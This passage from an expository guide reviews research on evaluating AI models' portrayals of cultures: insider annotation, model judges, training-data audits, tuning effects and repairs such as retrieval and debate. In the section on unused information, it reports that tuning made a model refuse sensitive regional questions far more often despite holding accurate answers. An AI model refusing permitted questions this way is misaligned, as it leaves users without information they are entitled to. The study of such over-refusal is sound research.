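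Age changed the answers about as much as nationality did. Older Saudi personas scored 58 points lower on individualism than young ones, while the gap between Saudis and Americans was 74 points in English and 54 in Arabic. The difference between young and old was similar for both nationalities. The model apparently applied one general idea of old people to both countries, although they have changed very differently over the past 60 years.

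Asseri and Asseri tested only one model, and it can't write a description. But a written answer could have the same fault. For example, a model might write, "Older people are more traditional, while young people in the cities are more modern." This account of disagreement may be true, but it would equally fit India, Egypt, Japan or Italy, so the reader learns nothing about how people in any of them disagree.

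### Testing answers for disagreement

An evaluator can check for this in the 400 answers about India from the test plan. Before reading them, she should look for evidence on each question from surveys, regional studies or several insiders with different backgrounds. She can then sort the questions into those on which Indians mostly agree, those on which they are known to differ, and those without good evidence. She should leave the last group out of the count.

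For the questions on which people differ, she can give each answer one of these labels:

- **Specific:** it says who differs and how, and the evidence supports it.
- **One-sided:** it presents one group's custom or opinion as everyone's.
- **Generic:** it mentions a difference that would fit almost any country.
- **Invented:** it describes a specific difference that the evidence contradicts.

The test also needs questions on which people agree. A model that added "but this varies by region" to every answer would do well on the disputed questions, but readers would wrongly conclude that Indians disagree about which side of the road to drive on. If 70% of answers to disputed questions and 60% of answers to undisputed ones report a difference, the model is mostly adding differences regardless of whether people disagree. If the second figure is 5%, the model is distinguishing between the two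 kinds of question.

Comparing the answers about Tamil Nadu with those about India is a further check. If both describe the same customs, the model may be presenting a national average as Tamil, or a Tamil custom as Indian. Where the customs differ, the answers about India should mention it. The answers about the United States show whether the model describes disagreement more readily for the asker's own country. For example, an answer might distinguish Texans from New Yorkers by their politics but Tamils from Punjabis only by their food, leaving out differences of opinion among Indians.

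An answer can report a difference and still be short. If someone asks when Indian shops hold sales, the usual reply would be "Around Diwali." Based on the INDICA respondents, a better one is "Around Diwali in much of the country, around Durga Puja in the east, and around both Diwali and Pongal in the south." Because there were so few respondents, the evaluator should check this with people from each region before she marks the shorter answer as one-sided.

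## Having members of the culture judge the answers

An evaluator can learn a lot by counting the facets, named dishes and sweeping statements in a set of answers, but members of a culture often object to things that no count covers. They also disagree with each other. An evaluator who wants their judgment has to decide whom to ask, what they should mark, and what to do when two of them give opposite verdicts.

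### Objections that a count misses

In *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI* (2025), Qadri, Díaz and colleagues asked 37 people in India, Pakistan and Sri Lanka to judge AI-generated pictures of their own cultures. Each participant wrote requests for an image generator, such as one for Punjabi women in front of a particular mosque in Lahore, and commented on the results individually. Groups then discussed the pictures in workshops of about four hours. The researchers deliberately let the participants decide what counted as a good representation.

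The objections fell into five groups:

- incorrectness, such as the wrong shape for the Lotus Tower, Sri Lanka's tallest structure;
- missingness, such as the lack of beaches and railway stations in pictures of Sri Lanka;
- specificity, such as clothes in a picture of Pakistan that looked more Arab than Pakistani;
- coherence, such as Tamil clothes and Chinese-looking lanterns in a scene of the Sinhalese new year;
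- connotation, such as a beard on every man in the pictures of Pakistan.

A standard score can measure whether a picture of the Lotus Tower is accurate, because the tower has only one shape. The pictures of bearded Pakistani men are harder to score. Many Pakistani men have beards, so no single picture was wrong, but participants thought the set repeated a Western stereotype. Sometimes they could not explain an objection and said only that a picture had "a vibe". The same five headings also work for text. For example, every detail in the incense answer may be correct, but it has the wrong connotations.

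Qadri and colleagues borrow the word "thick" from Ryle and Geertz to describe evaluations that include these social meanings. They would still use counts for questions with a definite answer and add group discussion for the rest. They also want members of a culture to help choose what researchers measure, instead of only filling in scales that others designed.

Thirty of the 37 participants were under 35. The study did not test whether discussion produced better judgments than the individual comments. Insiders' claims also need checking. One participant from Punjab said that no one covers her head any more, even in the villages, which an evaluator would mark as a sweeping statement if a model had written it.

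### Marking faults in 540 stories

Bhagat, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *TALES*, worked out the fullest procedure of this kind for text:

1. Nine people in focus groups and 15 working individually read English stories that GPT-4 had set in their home regions. They highlighted whatever seemed wrong and gave their reasons.
2. The researchers sorted these comments into seven categories of misrepresentation.
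3. They recruited 108 annotators from 71 cities, towns and villages, all native speakers of one of 13 Indian languages. Six models wrote stories of about 1,000 words set in the annotators' home towns, some in English and some in the local language.
4. After an hour of training, each annotator read five stories, highlighted the faults, gave each a category and a reason, and rated how relatable the story was from 1 to 5.

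Here is an example of each category, most of them from the first step:

| Category | In the story | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| Cultural inaccuracy | A wedding guest wears a *mundavalya* | Only the bride and groom wear one |
| Unlikely scenario | The streets of Pune are decorated for one wedding | Nobody is that rich |
| Cliché | Every South Indian household drinks filter coffee | Many people prefer tea |
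| Oversimplification | "Kolkata fish curry" | The city has many fish dishes, each with a name |
| Factual error | A character visits a named market in Guntur | The market does not exist |
| Linguistic inaccuracy | An aunt is called "Phuphaji" | The word means a father's sister's husband |
| Logical error | The temple priest is Father Thomas | He would work in a church |

The annotators marked 2,925 faults, or 5.4 per story, and 88% of the stories had at least one. That percentage sounds worse than it is, because it includes grammar and plot mistakes and trivial points, such as a temple described as 200 feet tall instead of 216. A thousand-word story also has more room for faults than a short answer. At the same rate, a 150-word answer would average about 0.8. The study had no human-written stories for comparison, so we don't know how many faults the annotators would have found in those.

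Only one person annotated each story, and a second person from the same town might have marked different things. In the first step, a participant objected that Kashi Yatra, a wedding ritual in which the groom pretends to renounce the world, was "not a ritual in our culture". Many Tamil Brahmin families do perform it, so whether the story was wrong depends on which family it was about.

Stories in Hindi, Bengali, Nepali and Tamil had 56% more faults than English ones. Stories in the other nine languages, which have less text online, had about four times as many. Most of the extra faults were linguistic. Cultural inaccuracies fell from 0.8 per story in English to 0.7 in the first group and 0.4 in the second, which Bhagat and colleagues attribute to these stories mentioning fewer culturally specific things. The higher total for Telugu, for example, therefore mainly reflects the models' weaker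 Telugu rather than much poorer knowledge of Telugu life.

Stories set in places with fewer than 100,000 people had a median of one more fault than those set in cities of over a million. The difference is real but modest. In a random pair with one story from each group, the chance that the story about the smaller place has more faults is 21 percentage points higher than the chance that it has fewer. The published comparison doesn't adjust for language, which could account for some of the difference.

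The results by model show why a count of faults can mislead:

| Model | Faults per story | Culturally specific items per story | Share of items misrepresented | Relatability (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.5 | 45.7 | 8.6% | 3.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.9 | 87.1 | 4.5% | 4.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5.2 | 73.5 | 7.1% | 3.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.8 | 75.9 | 8.3% | 3.2 |
| Qwen3 32B | 6.5 | 62.0 | 10.9% | 2.8 |
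| Aya 32B | 7.8 | 69.6 | 11.4% | 2.7 |

Llama had the fewest faults partly because it named the fewest things. A story that says only that the family "ate a festive meal" names no dish that could be wrong. Gemini named almost twice as many items as Llama, but the share it misrepresented was about half as large. The number of faults was only weakly related to how relatable people found a story. The rank correlation was −0.27, which accounts for about 7% of the variation in the ranks, so evaluators should ask for an overall rating as well as the marks.

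The researchers then turned the faults into 1,683 standalone questions, which people checked. The six models answered 76.9% of them correctly in English and 59.8% in the Indian languages. They did about as well on the questions based on their own mistakes, averaging 76% in English and 60% in the Indian languages. Those questions are a better test of whether a model lacked the knowledge, so ignorance does not explain most of the errors in English.

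A question does give the model some help, though. "Which of these dishes is typically not served at wedding feasts?" implies that one of them isn't, while a request for a story contains no such hint. In addition, more than 40% of the English questions were multiple-choice or true-or-false, although guessing alone would have scored only about 15% on the whole English set. In the Indian languages, the models got two in five questions wrong, so missing knowledge or a weak command of the language could explain a good share of the faults there.

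### Choosing an answer and explaining it

Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, tested the difference between recognising a right answer and giving one. Their benchmark, CAB-Igbo, has 296 questions about the Igbo, a people of about 30 million in southern Nigeria, on subjects such as kinship, food, funerals and proverbs. Native speakers reviewed every question and changed or removed those they could not agree on. Each question has a multiple-choice version and a version that asks for an explanation in two to four sentences.

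A linguist who is a native speaker scored eight models' explanations for 59 of the questions. Gemini 2.0 Flash chose the right option 97.2% of the time but gave a fully accurate explanation only 26.0% of the time. The figures for GPT-4o mini were 87.0% and 2.3%. A multiple-choice score is therefore not a reliable measure of how well a model explains a culture.

The gap may be partly because some wrong options are easy to rule out. One question is about a proverb on sharing, first within the extended family and then within the nuclear family. One wrong option recommends strictly equal individual portions "to promote absolute egalitarianism", which someone who had never heard of the Igbo could probably rule out. Giving the multiple-choice version to people who have never heard of the Igbo would show how much of the 97.2% requires any knowledge of Igbo life.

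The linguist, however, scored the explanations strictly, under instructions to give the lower score when in doubt, and nobody else scored the same answers. The linguist also gave each of the 1,415 answers the same score for accuracy as for depth. Uzor and colleagues argue that a false explanation can't be deep, which is true, but a correct one can be brief, so the two scales seem to have worked as a single scale. A more generous marker would have narrowed the gap but would hardly have closed it, since the linguist's main verdict on 93% of the answers in English was that they were hallucinations (made up).

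### Criteria written with communities

Insiders can also decide in advance what counts as a good portrayal. For *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026) held hour-long workshops with ten blind or partially sighted people in the UK, nine people from Tamil Nadu and eight from Kerala. Each group looked at pictures of two objects that matter to it, such as a guide cane or the *mridangam*, a South Indian drum. Participants said which pictures they would show to the public and what a picture had to get right. The researchers turned these answers into a rubric for each object, with about five to ten yes-or-no criteria that a picture had to meet in full.

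Johnson and colleagues also had GPT-4o write rubrics for the same objects. Its rubric for a braille notetaker required a display for visual feedback, which is no use to a blind person. Its rubric for the *mridangam* left out the black disc on the drumhead that gives the drum its tone. But its rubric for a Keralan sari largely matched the workshop's. They therefore suggest having insiders review a model's draft first and holding full workshops only if the draft is badly wrong, which would save time.

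Some of the criteria expressed preferences rather than facts. Braille notetakers come with either a braille keyboard or an ordinary one, but blind participants wanted pictures to show the braille kind, partly because it fits their campaigns for public funding. That is a fair request for a picture that represents them, but a model asked what these devices look like should still describe both kinds.

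### Model judges on cultural content

Having insiders check a small sample and leaving the rest to a model judge saves money, but the model can misjudge cultural accuracy. In CAB-Igbo, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored the answers of the other seven models. Its agreement with the linguist, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.83 for the quality of the language and 0.11 for cultural accuracy. On average it gave 0.57 out of 2 for accuracy, and the linguist gave 0.05. Kappa tends to be low when nearly all of one person's scores are the same, and the linguist's severity may account for some of the difference, but probably not for a tenfold gap in the averages.

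Other judges have done much better. In *The Culture Within* (2026), two judges decided whether a response fitted a documented norm, with kappas of 0.72 and 0.73 against human annotators. *CURE* (2025) reports correlations of 0.72 to 0.81 between its judge and three trained annotators. Comparing an answer with a written norm is easier than knowing the norm, which probably explains some of the contrast with CAB-Igbo. The judges in *The Culture Within* were stricter than people, while those in *DIWALI* (2025), a study of texts adapted for India, were more generous.

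A model judge that works for one culture may fail for another. *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026) compared model judges with representatives of five African communities who rated AI-generated stories. GPT-5.5's scores correlated at 0.70 with the Hausa representatives' scores but at only 0.28 with the AmaXhosa representatives' scores, and no model judge had a statistically significant correlation for the AmaXhosa. The AmaXhosa representatives agreed with each other moderately well, so disagreement among them doesn't explain the failure.

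A high percentage of agreement can also be worth very little. When GPT-4o applied the community rubrics to 50 new pictures of each object, it reached the same overall verdict as a human annotator on 78% to 88% of them. But few of the pictures were any good, so a judge that rejected everything without looking would have done about as well:

| Object | Pictures the annotator accepted | Agreement with GPT-4o | Agreement with a judge that always says no |
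|---|---|---|---|
| Guide cane | 40% | 84% | 60% |
| Braille notetaker | 8% | 82% | 92% |
| *Pallanguzhi* (board game) | 18% | 78% | 82% |
| *Mridangam* (drum) | 10% | 84% | 90% |
| Kasavu sari | 12% | 88% | 88% |
| *Chundan Vallam* (racing boat) | 0% | 83% | 100% |

GPT-4o did clearly better than the automatic "no" only for the guide cane. The results for single criteria are more useful. GPT-4o agreed with the annotator 98% of the time on whether a cane was white, and 39% of the time on whether the braille was valid. An evaluator could use the model to check the colour and have a person check the braille.

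### Recruiting and paying insiders

Nationality is a poor guide to who can judge an answer. A Kashmiri participant in the South Asian workshops objected that pictures of "a Kashmiri woman" seemed to treat a hijab as a sign of diversity, although Muslims are the majority where she lives. She wanted to see Muslim women without hijabs and non-Muslim women. A panel representing India as a whole might easily have included nobody who would notice the problem. TALES matched annotators to stories by town. If that is impractical, an evaluator can follow *Culturally-Aware Conversations* (2025), which recruited people by nationality through an online platform, then asked them to describe their cultural background and name the culture they knew best.

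The number of annotators needed depends on how rare a view the evaluator wants to include. *CuBEs* (2026) used at least five for each of 12 cultures. If one member in five holds some view, a random panel of five has a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of including nobody who holds it. A panel of 15 has a 4% chance of missing that view and a 21% chance of missing one held by one member in ten. Real panels do worse because they aren't random. For instance, the focus groups and surveys used to develop the categories in TALES drew participants from a single academic institution, and their average age was about 24.

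It helps to have everyone read some of the same answers, to show how much insiders disagree, and to give each person some answers that nobody else reads, to cover more of the model's output. Of the 400 answers about India in the test plan, 15 people could cover 180 if each read the same 30 and ten of their own. The annotators in TALES had two hours for five stories of about 1,000 words each. At that pace, 40 answers of 250 words would take each person four hours.

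Pay varies widely. *CuBEs* followed its platform's local rates, which were $5 an hour in India, $7 in Nigeria and $15 in Germany. *Culturally-Aware Conversations* paid $20 an hour. The rubric workshops paid £75 in the UK and ₹500 (less than £5) in India, a larger gap than the difference in living costs. A single rate is easier to defend when people in several countries do the same work for one study, but the evaluator should publish what each group was paid in either case.

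### When insiders disagree

Participants in the rubric workshops disagreed on a third of the pictures. In *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (2026), native Arabic speakers rated the cultural appropriateness of models' answers from 1 to 5. One answer about whether a man can marry two women at the same time received scores of 1, 1 and 5, because the raters differed over how thoroughly it should deal with religious law. The average of 2.3 suggests a mediocre answer, but none of the raters thought it was mediocre. The 50 most disputed answers all received both a 1 and a 5. Since the researchers picked the answers with the widest spread, this shows that such splits happen but not how often.

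AlKhamissi and colleagues object to benchmarks that take a majority vote as the correct answer, because this treats disagreement as noise when it is part of cultural life. The objection is right about some disagreements, and the evaluator has to find out which. In *CulturalFrames* (2025), annotators gave a reason with every rating of a picture. Sometimes they disagreed because they had noticed different problems, and sometimes because they minded the same problem to different degrees. In the Pakistani workshop, two participants described different ways of celebrating Nauroz, and a third had never heard of anyone celebrating it in Lahore or Karachi. They filled this gap in knowledge by talking to each other. The group also disagreed about whether pictures of Pakistani women should show Western clothes, but this was a difference of opinion that they could not settle by exchanging facts.

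Members of the culture should first rate the answers alone and write down their reasons, because in a discussion people may follow whoever sounds most confident. They should then discuss the answers they rated differently. If they still disagree, the evaluator should report the split, for example "nine of 15 accepted this answer, and five of the six who objected said that it left out Muslim weddings". She shouldn't attribute the split to age or religion, because 15 people are too few to support that conclusion. Comparing insiders with outsiders doesn't replace this step because it misses differences of opinion among insiders, as *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) argues in its study of reclaimed slurs.

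Low agreement scores can mislead as well. In *Toward Cultural Alignment*, the Xichangana representatives broadly agreed that the stories were inadequate, yet they had the lowest agreement score of the five communities, 0.33 compared with 0.81 for the Hausa. They all gave the stories low scores that were close together, so they disagreed only about small distinctions.

Johnson and colleagues dropped any criterion that participants strongly disputed, such as whether a guide cane may have red reflective tape. This gives a rubric everyone can accept, but they acknowledge it can reproduce the dominant view. If participants strongly dispute a criterion about a minority's wedding customs, for example, the rubric will leave those customs out. It is safer to keep a disputed criterion, label it as disputed, and give the scores with and without it.

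### Who speaks for a community

The verdict depends partly on which members of the culture are chosen as judges. In Pakistan, participants debated whether pictures of their cities should be "very clean". One said that officials and ambassadors would want whitewashed pictures, but she and others wanted the stray cats and electricity poles. A panel from the tourist board would probably have preferred the clean version. Members of a culture can also be fond of clichés about themselves, as some of the French survey respondents were.

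No panel can settle who has the right to speak for a people, so the evaluator should state who took part, who chose them, and what power they had. Johnson and colleagues describe their workshops as consultation. Participants gave their views once, and the researchers decided which criteria to keep. A community that owned the project could also have chosen the objects, rejected the rubric, or refused to let anyone automate it.

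### What insiders cannot judge

Members of a culture can judge whether an answer is accurate and treats their people with dignity, but they are poorly placed to judge whether an outsider will understand it, because they fill in missing context without noticing. A participant in TALES wanted a story about a Kolkata wedding to call the floor decorations *alpana* instead of using the general Indian word *rangoli*. The correction is right, but a reader in Ohio may know neither word. The story needs to tell her that the family paints patterns on the floor for the wedding and that Bengalis call them *alpana*.

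None of these studies asked outsiders what they had understood. A simple way to find out is to have an outsider read the answer, put it away and explain the custom in her own words. Someone from the culture can then check her explanation, which may contain mistakes that weren't in the model's answer.

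## Finding the cause of a poor portrayal and correcting it

Members of a culture can tell an evaluator that an answer about Indian food leaves out the north-east, but not why. The evaluator needs to find the cause because different causes need different fixes. For example, training on more text from Nagaland won't fix the omission if the model already has the information but doesn't mention it.

### Four causes and how to tell them apart

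Suppose a model keeps answering "What do people in India eat?" without mentioning the north-eastern states. There are at least four possible causes, and each predicts something different:

1. The model saw too little text about the region. It should then also do badly when someone asks directly what people eat in Nagaland, however they word the question.
2. The text it saw came mostly from outsiders or dwelt on what they found remarkable. The model can then answer the direct question, but with the dishes that surprise visitors, and the same dishes turn up when someone asks for a family's weekly shopping list.
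3. Tuning narrowed its answers. The base model, which has had only pretraining, should then mention the north-east more often than the finished assistant does.
4. The model has the information but doesn't use it. It should then answer the direct question well, and adding "in every part of the country" to the original question should bring the region in.

More than one of these causes can apply, since tuning may be why the model doesn't use that information. Testing for the third cause is possible only if the developer has released the base model. Base models continue text instead of answering questions, so the evaluator should give the base and tuned models the same opening, such as "A short guide to what people eat in India:".

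### How much text there is

Researchers can look for missing text directly when the training data is public. In *FineWeb-CLaR*, Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues (2026) audited two public collections of web pages containing 30.9 billion documents in total. They were able to infer a region from the web address for about a quarter of the pages. For each pairing of a language and a region, they grouped the text into topics and assigned every topic to one of 14 categories of culture, such as values or artifacts.

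At the level of large world regions, all 266 combinations of region and category had at least 50 documents, although the amounts differed more than a hundredfold between regions. An earlier version of the audit, which used a sample with about one fiftieth of the English text, had found gaps across the whole Caribbean, but these disappeared when the researchers counted everything.

Fifty documents out of 30.9 billion is a very low threshold. The method also had to assign every topic to a category, so Chinese pages about digital devices count as evidence on "artifacts". Two people who sorted 100 topics by hand often disagreed (kappa = 0.25), and the final automatic labels matched the category they settled on only 22% of the time. The document counts are therefore more trustworthy than the categories.

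Gaps do appear when the documents are broken down by both language and region. The collections have only 546 documents in Chichewa from Malawi. About a third of the language–region pairings that the researchers analysed got more than half of their documents from a single website, and 83 pairings got all of them from one. For those 83, the website is typically a multilingual portal or a site full of machine translations, so a region can have many documents that its residents didn't write.

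A model also learns from the smaller datasets used after pretraining. *The Culture Funnel* (Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to label 5.6 million texts from ten datasets. The model labelled 65% of a pretraining sample as having cultural content, compared with 12% of the example requests used for Olmo 3's instruction training, 18% of a dataset for preference tuning, and less than 1% of a dataset for reasoning.

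Part of the drop from 65% to 12% comes from a change of subject, because 42% of the instruction examples were mathematics. The published rates imply that about 26% of the instruction examples would be cultural if they had the same mix of subjects as the pretraining sample, so the change of subject accounts for roughly a quarter of the drop. Length probably explains some of the rest, because the researchers labelled whole documents from pretraining but only the users' requests from the later stages, and a long document is more likely to mention something cultural. The figures show that an assistant gets little practice in talking about culture, but not that it forgets what it learned earlier.

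### Text that explains a culture

A large amount of text about a culture can still give a poor picture of it. Zhou and colleagues base this argument on indexicality, the linguistic term for how a habit becomes associated with a group. Once people notice the association, as with Midwesterners saying "pop", it becomes a belief that can outlast the habit. People still describe "authentic" Pittsburghers as unpretentious and fond of sport, an image that goes back to the city's industrial working class, although many residents now work in health care or higher education.

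Zhou and colleagues conclude that projects collecting statements about cultures "can only learn stereotypes". This goes too far, since people also remark on things that are true, such as which side of the road Indians drive on. Their position paper includes no experiment. A direct test would be to train two copies of a model on equal amounts of text about one region, one on guidebooks and expatriate forums and the other on recipes, local news and residents' complaints. Members of the culture would then judge descriptions from both.

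*Measuring Meta-Cultural Competency*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, offers some indirect evidence and may also help explain why different models make the same mistakes. The researchers asked eight models the same questions about 170 countries, covering nine subjects, and recorded the probability of each possible answer. They then compared the answers for different countries using two measures. Effective rank counts the distinct patterns in the answers, and the spectral gap ratio shows how far the answers agree across countries.

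Currencies vary widely between countries, and few countries share one. Food should vary widely too, but with clusters of countries that share ingredients and dishes. *Why every language model struggles with the same culture questions* (2026), from MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, reports that all eight models treated food like currency. The researchers infer that models learn national dishes as separate labels. Models would be likely to learn this from text that introduces each country by its most famous dish and never mentions that the neighbours eat it too. Size didn't help, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama did better than the 70-billion-parameter one.

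The human evidence is less clear-cut. Eighty people ranked the nine subjects by how much they expected answers to differ between countries, and they also put national dishes near the country-specific end, along with currency. The models differ from people most clearly on convenience foods, which people expected to be much the same everywhere. The study did not test any large closed models.

In a second experiment, the researchers simulated 1,200 conversations in which six models recommended recipes. The Llama models, which had captured the patterns between countries better, also asked better questions and suggested more suitable recipes. But the volunteers who read a sample found the recipes repetitive and often clichéd.

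### What tuning changes

Tuning can narrow what a model writes, though the stage responsible varies. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measured this in stories by OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. It used the branching factor, roughly the number of likely continuations a model has at each step. In the 7-billion-parameter version, training on example answers lowered the branching factor by 42.3% and training on preference pairs lowered it by 20.5%. In the 13-billion version, the figures were 14.9% and 25.6%. The stories were not specifically about culture, but the result suggests that preference tuning is not to blame for every narrow answer. *Whose Norms?* (2026), which studied cultural dilemmas, also found that the change from base model to assistant differed between model families.

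Each training stage starts from the model that the previous stage produced, so an evaluator needs to compare different training sequences to attribute a poor portrayal to one stage. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) trains models along five routes, for example with preference pairs before or after rewards. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) includes versions of Olmo 3 trained with rewards directly after pretraining.

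It is less clear whether tuning also teaches empty disclaimers, as Shahid suggested. The evaluator can check this with a reward model, which predicts the answer people would prefer and supplies the rewards in training. She gives it pairs of answers that are identical except that one opens with a sentence about how diverse the region is. If the reward model consistently scores that version higher, training on its scores would encourage empty disclaimers. She should repeat the test in several languages, because *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) found that reward models score inconsistently across languages.

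### Information that stays out of the answer

Models often have information that they don't use, at least in English. Veselovsky and colleagues got more local answers just by naming the country. The models in TALES could answer about three quarters of the English questions based on their own mistakes.

Zahraei and colleagues studied the narrower problem of models refusing to answer. On their 29 sensitive questions about the Middle East and North Africa, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 refused 9.3% of the time after training on examples, 18.6% after training on preference pairs and 35.7% after the final stage. The accuracy of its answers rose from 0.60 to 0.67 and then stayed there. Tuning therefore made the model refuse more often, with no sign that it had lost the information. However, the later versions answered fewer questions, so the accuracy scores don't cover exactly the same ones.

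When models refused to answer, the probabilities they gave to the answer options were slightly closer to real survey results than the answers they gave freely (0.718 compared with 0.690). Some of this difference may come from the subjects of the questions, because the models refused most often on questions about LGBTQ+ people, where they were fairly accurate, and readily gave poor answers about gender equality.

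Zahraei and colleagues sorted the 29 questions into three groups. Models often refused to answer 11 of them despite having reasonably accurate information, answered nine readily but wrongly, and did well on the other nine. The researchers expect only training data from the region to help with the nine that models got wrong. Unlike a refusal, a confident wrong answer doesn't show an outsider that something is missing.

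### More local data and regional models

To make up for missing text, developers have built several models for India by training on Indian languages. *Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2025) compared six of these with six global models. The tests included 94 opinion questions on which Indians and Americans differ, and questions about customs, such as whether a guest may eat with her left hand. The Indian models matched Indian answers no better than the global ones did. On values, the average American respondent was closer to Indian opinion than any of the Indian models was.

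Agarwal and colleagues also had 115 Indians write about a favourite festival, food and public figure, and write an email asking a boss for a holiday. Some received suggestions from an Indian or a global model, and both models introduced westernised or exoticised wording. These results are better evidence about portrayal than the opinion questions, and they show that a model built in a country can still describe it as an outsider would.

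The two tests of customs had only 46 and 29 questions about India, so the margins of error for a single model are about 14 and 18 percentage points, and a modest improvement could easily have gone unnoticed. Some of the Indian models were global models with extra training, and a few of these did worse than the model they started from. The study is therefore better evidence about adding Indian text late than about including it from the start. Agarwal and colleagues blame a lack of Indian material in pretraining, which is plausible, but they didn't test this by varying that material.

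Models built elsewhere have similar problems. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a Chinese-built model answered about 7 on a ten-point survey scale for nearly every persona, although Chinese respondents averaged 2.8. Of the 26 models that Zahraei and colleagues tested, one built for Arabic had the largest excess of refusals on sensitive questions.

Adding more languages isn't enough either. Sahu and colleagues found that more languages increased the number of places a dataset covered, but soon stopped raising the share of cultural content. How people had made the data mattered more. Volunteers and other contributors from many language communities wrote the Aya dataset, and 68% of it was cultural.

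### Fine-tuning on survey answers

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a small, specialised dataset. In *Aligned but Flattened*, Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026) fine-tuned six models on World Values Survey answers from 20 people in each of 14 countries. They then had the models answer as other respondents from the same countries. Fine-tuning brought every model closer to those respondents' real answers, by 1.7 to 11.9 points out of 100.

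Fine-tuning also made the models distinguish less between countries. Diversity was measured as the average difference between the answers of two personas from different countries. The models scored between 17.5 and 31.2 before fine-tuning and all scored below 11 afterwards, while real respondents scored 37.9. One version of Gemma 2 fell to 0.5, so its Nigerian and Australian personas, for example, gave almost the same answers.

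The human figure is a demanding standard because it includes disagreements between individuals, even within one country. A model that always gave each country's most common answer would score lower than people, even if it never confused the countries. But this could explain a score of 0.5 only if the same answer were the most common in all 14 countries on nearly every question, which is very unlikely.

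The score for matching people encouraged this result because, as with the wedding meals, a model that always predicts the most common answer matches more individuals than one that reproduces the real split. Someone who fine-tunes a model on cultural data should therefore check whether its descriptions still report disagreement, as well as whether its survey score improved. Training on local people's preferences has a similar risk. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) warns that pooling preferences by country can hide minorities and reinforce essentialist ideas about culture.

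### Retrieval

Retrieval searches a collection for relevant passages and adds them to the prompt, leaving the model unchanged. In *LLMs as Cultural Archives*, Tonga, Liu and colleagues (2026) built such a collection from GPT-4o's own knowledge. They asked GPT-4o for statements about daily life in five countries, each linking one action to another, and then had it extend these into chains, such as the steps of a breakfast in Indonesia in order.

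GPT-4o's statements about a country were mostly more specific to that country when it wrote in English. Local evaluators judged 57% of its English statements about Egypt to be specific to Egypt, but only 13% of its Arabic ones. This may be partly because Arabic is spoken in many countries. Selecting for specificity also excludes true statements about habits shared with other countries, such as reheating leftovers. A collection chosen this way could easily bring back the bias toward the exotic that the repair was supposed to remove.

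The researchers then gave the statements and chains to smaller models:

| Test | Model | Without retrieval | With Arabic statements from the collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about Arab countries (% correct) | Qwen2.5 7B, base | 49.3 | 59.6 |
| | Qwen2.5 7B, tuned | 48.7 | 50.8 |
| | Llama 3.1 8B, tuned | 49.3 | 37.2 |
| | Gemma 2 9B, tuned | 57.3 | 42.9 |

Each question had three options, so guessing would score about 33%. The same material raised one model's score by ten points and lowered another's by 14. On questions about Indonesia, the average gain was at most 1.2 points. Results for English stories were better. Two annotators rated how well each story reflected the country's customs on a scale of 1 to 10, and chains from the collection raised Llama's average for Egypt from 6.3 to 8.7.

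Taking the passages from another model also brings in that model's mistakes and clichés. A named cookery writer or a regional survey is a better source, because the reader can check it. Even then, retrieval supplies facts but may not change the point of view. InsideOut found that passages from Wikipedia or Reddit didn't make GPT-4o's reporters sound any less like outsiders.

### Instructions, self-critique and debate

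The easiest repairs change only the prompt or add another round of answers. *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (Ki, Rudinger and colleagues, 2025) compared several of these repairs on 2,600 short stories about etiquette in 75 countries. The models had to label a character's behaviour as acceptable, unacceptable or neither.

Seven models with 7 to 9 billion parameters averaged 48.6% correct when the prompt named only the country. Adding the relevant norm to the prompt raised this to 66.9%, and having the models criticise their own answers raised it to 68.9%. Most of the improvement came from supplying the norm. An outsider usually can't supply it, because it is what they are asking about, but the developer of a travel app could.

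In the debates, two models answered, commented on each other's answers and then answered again. If they still disagreed, a 27-billion-parameter model chose between them. Debate beat the models' individual scores in 20 of 21 pairings, and accuracy also became more even across groups of countries. However, the larger model scored 79.2% on its own, and only two of the 21 pairings matched that in the basic version of the debate, so asking the larger model directly would usually have been more accurate.

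Unlike a description, these tasks have a single right label. Two models that debate until they agree may drop a minority custom because only one of them mentioned it. Criticism can also change an answer in unwanted ways, as when InsideOut's rewrites made the reporters sound like outsiders everywhere, including in the United States.

Adding more detail about a person can also backfire. *Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026) found that demographic profiles in the prompt brought many models' answers closer to people's by treating members of a group as alike. Its measure of this stereotyping rose from 28% in the 8-billion-parameter Llama to 55% in the 70-billion-parameter one, so a more capable model doesn't necessarily stereotype less.

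### A diagnostic table

After any repair, the evaluator should ask questions that she didn't use to develop it, include the home country as a control, and have members of the culture read some of the new answers.

| Symptom | Likely cause | First repair to try | How the repair can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model gets a place wrong even when asked about it directly | Too little text | Retrieve a passage by someone who lives there | The answer presents one family's or one website's account as everybody's |
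| The details are true, but they are always the ones that surprise visitors | Text by or for outsiders | Add everyday sources, such as menus and local recipes | A handful of ordinary dishes becomes the new cliché |
| The base model mentions more variety than the finished assistant | Narrowing during tuning | Ask for one answer that covers several groups and how they differ | The model invents differences to meet the request |
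| The model declines a question about opinions | Tuning on sensitive subjects | Supply published survey results and ask for a summary | A national average hides a split |
| The model answers a direct question well but leaves the same facts out of a general answer | Unused information | Name the regions or groups in the prompt | The model lists them even when they don't differ |

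## Writing and scoring a good explanation

An evaluator needs to know what a good answer looks like before repairing a model. Researchers have proposed several descriptions of a culturally competent model, and developers publish rules for their own models. These descriptions and rules are too general to score an answer to "What do people in India eat?", but a large survey of Indian diets makes a more exact standard possible.

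### Proposals from researchers

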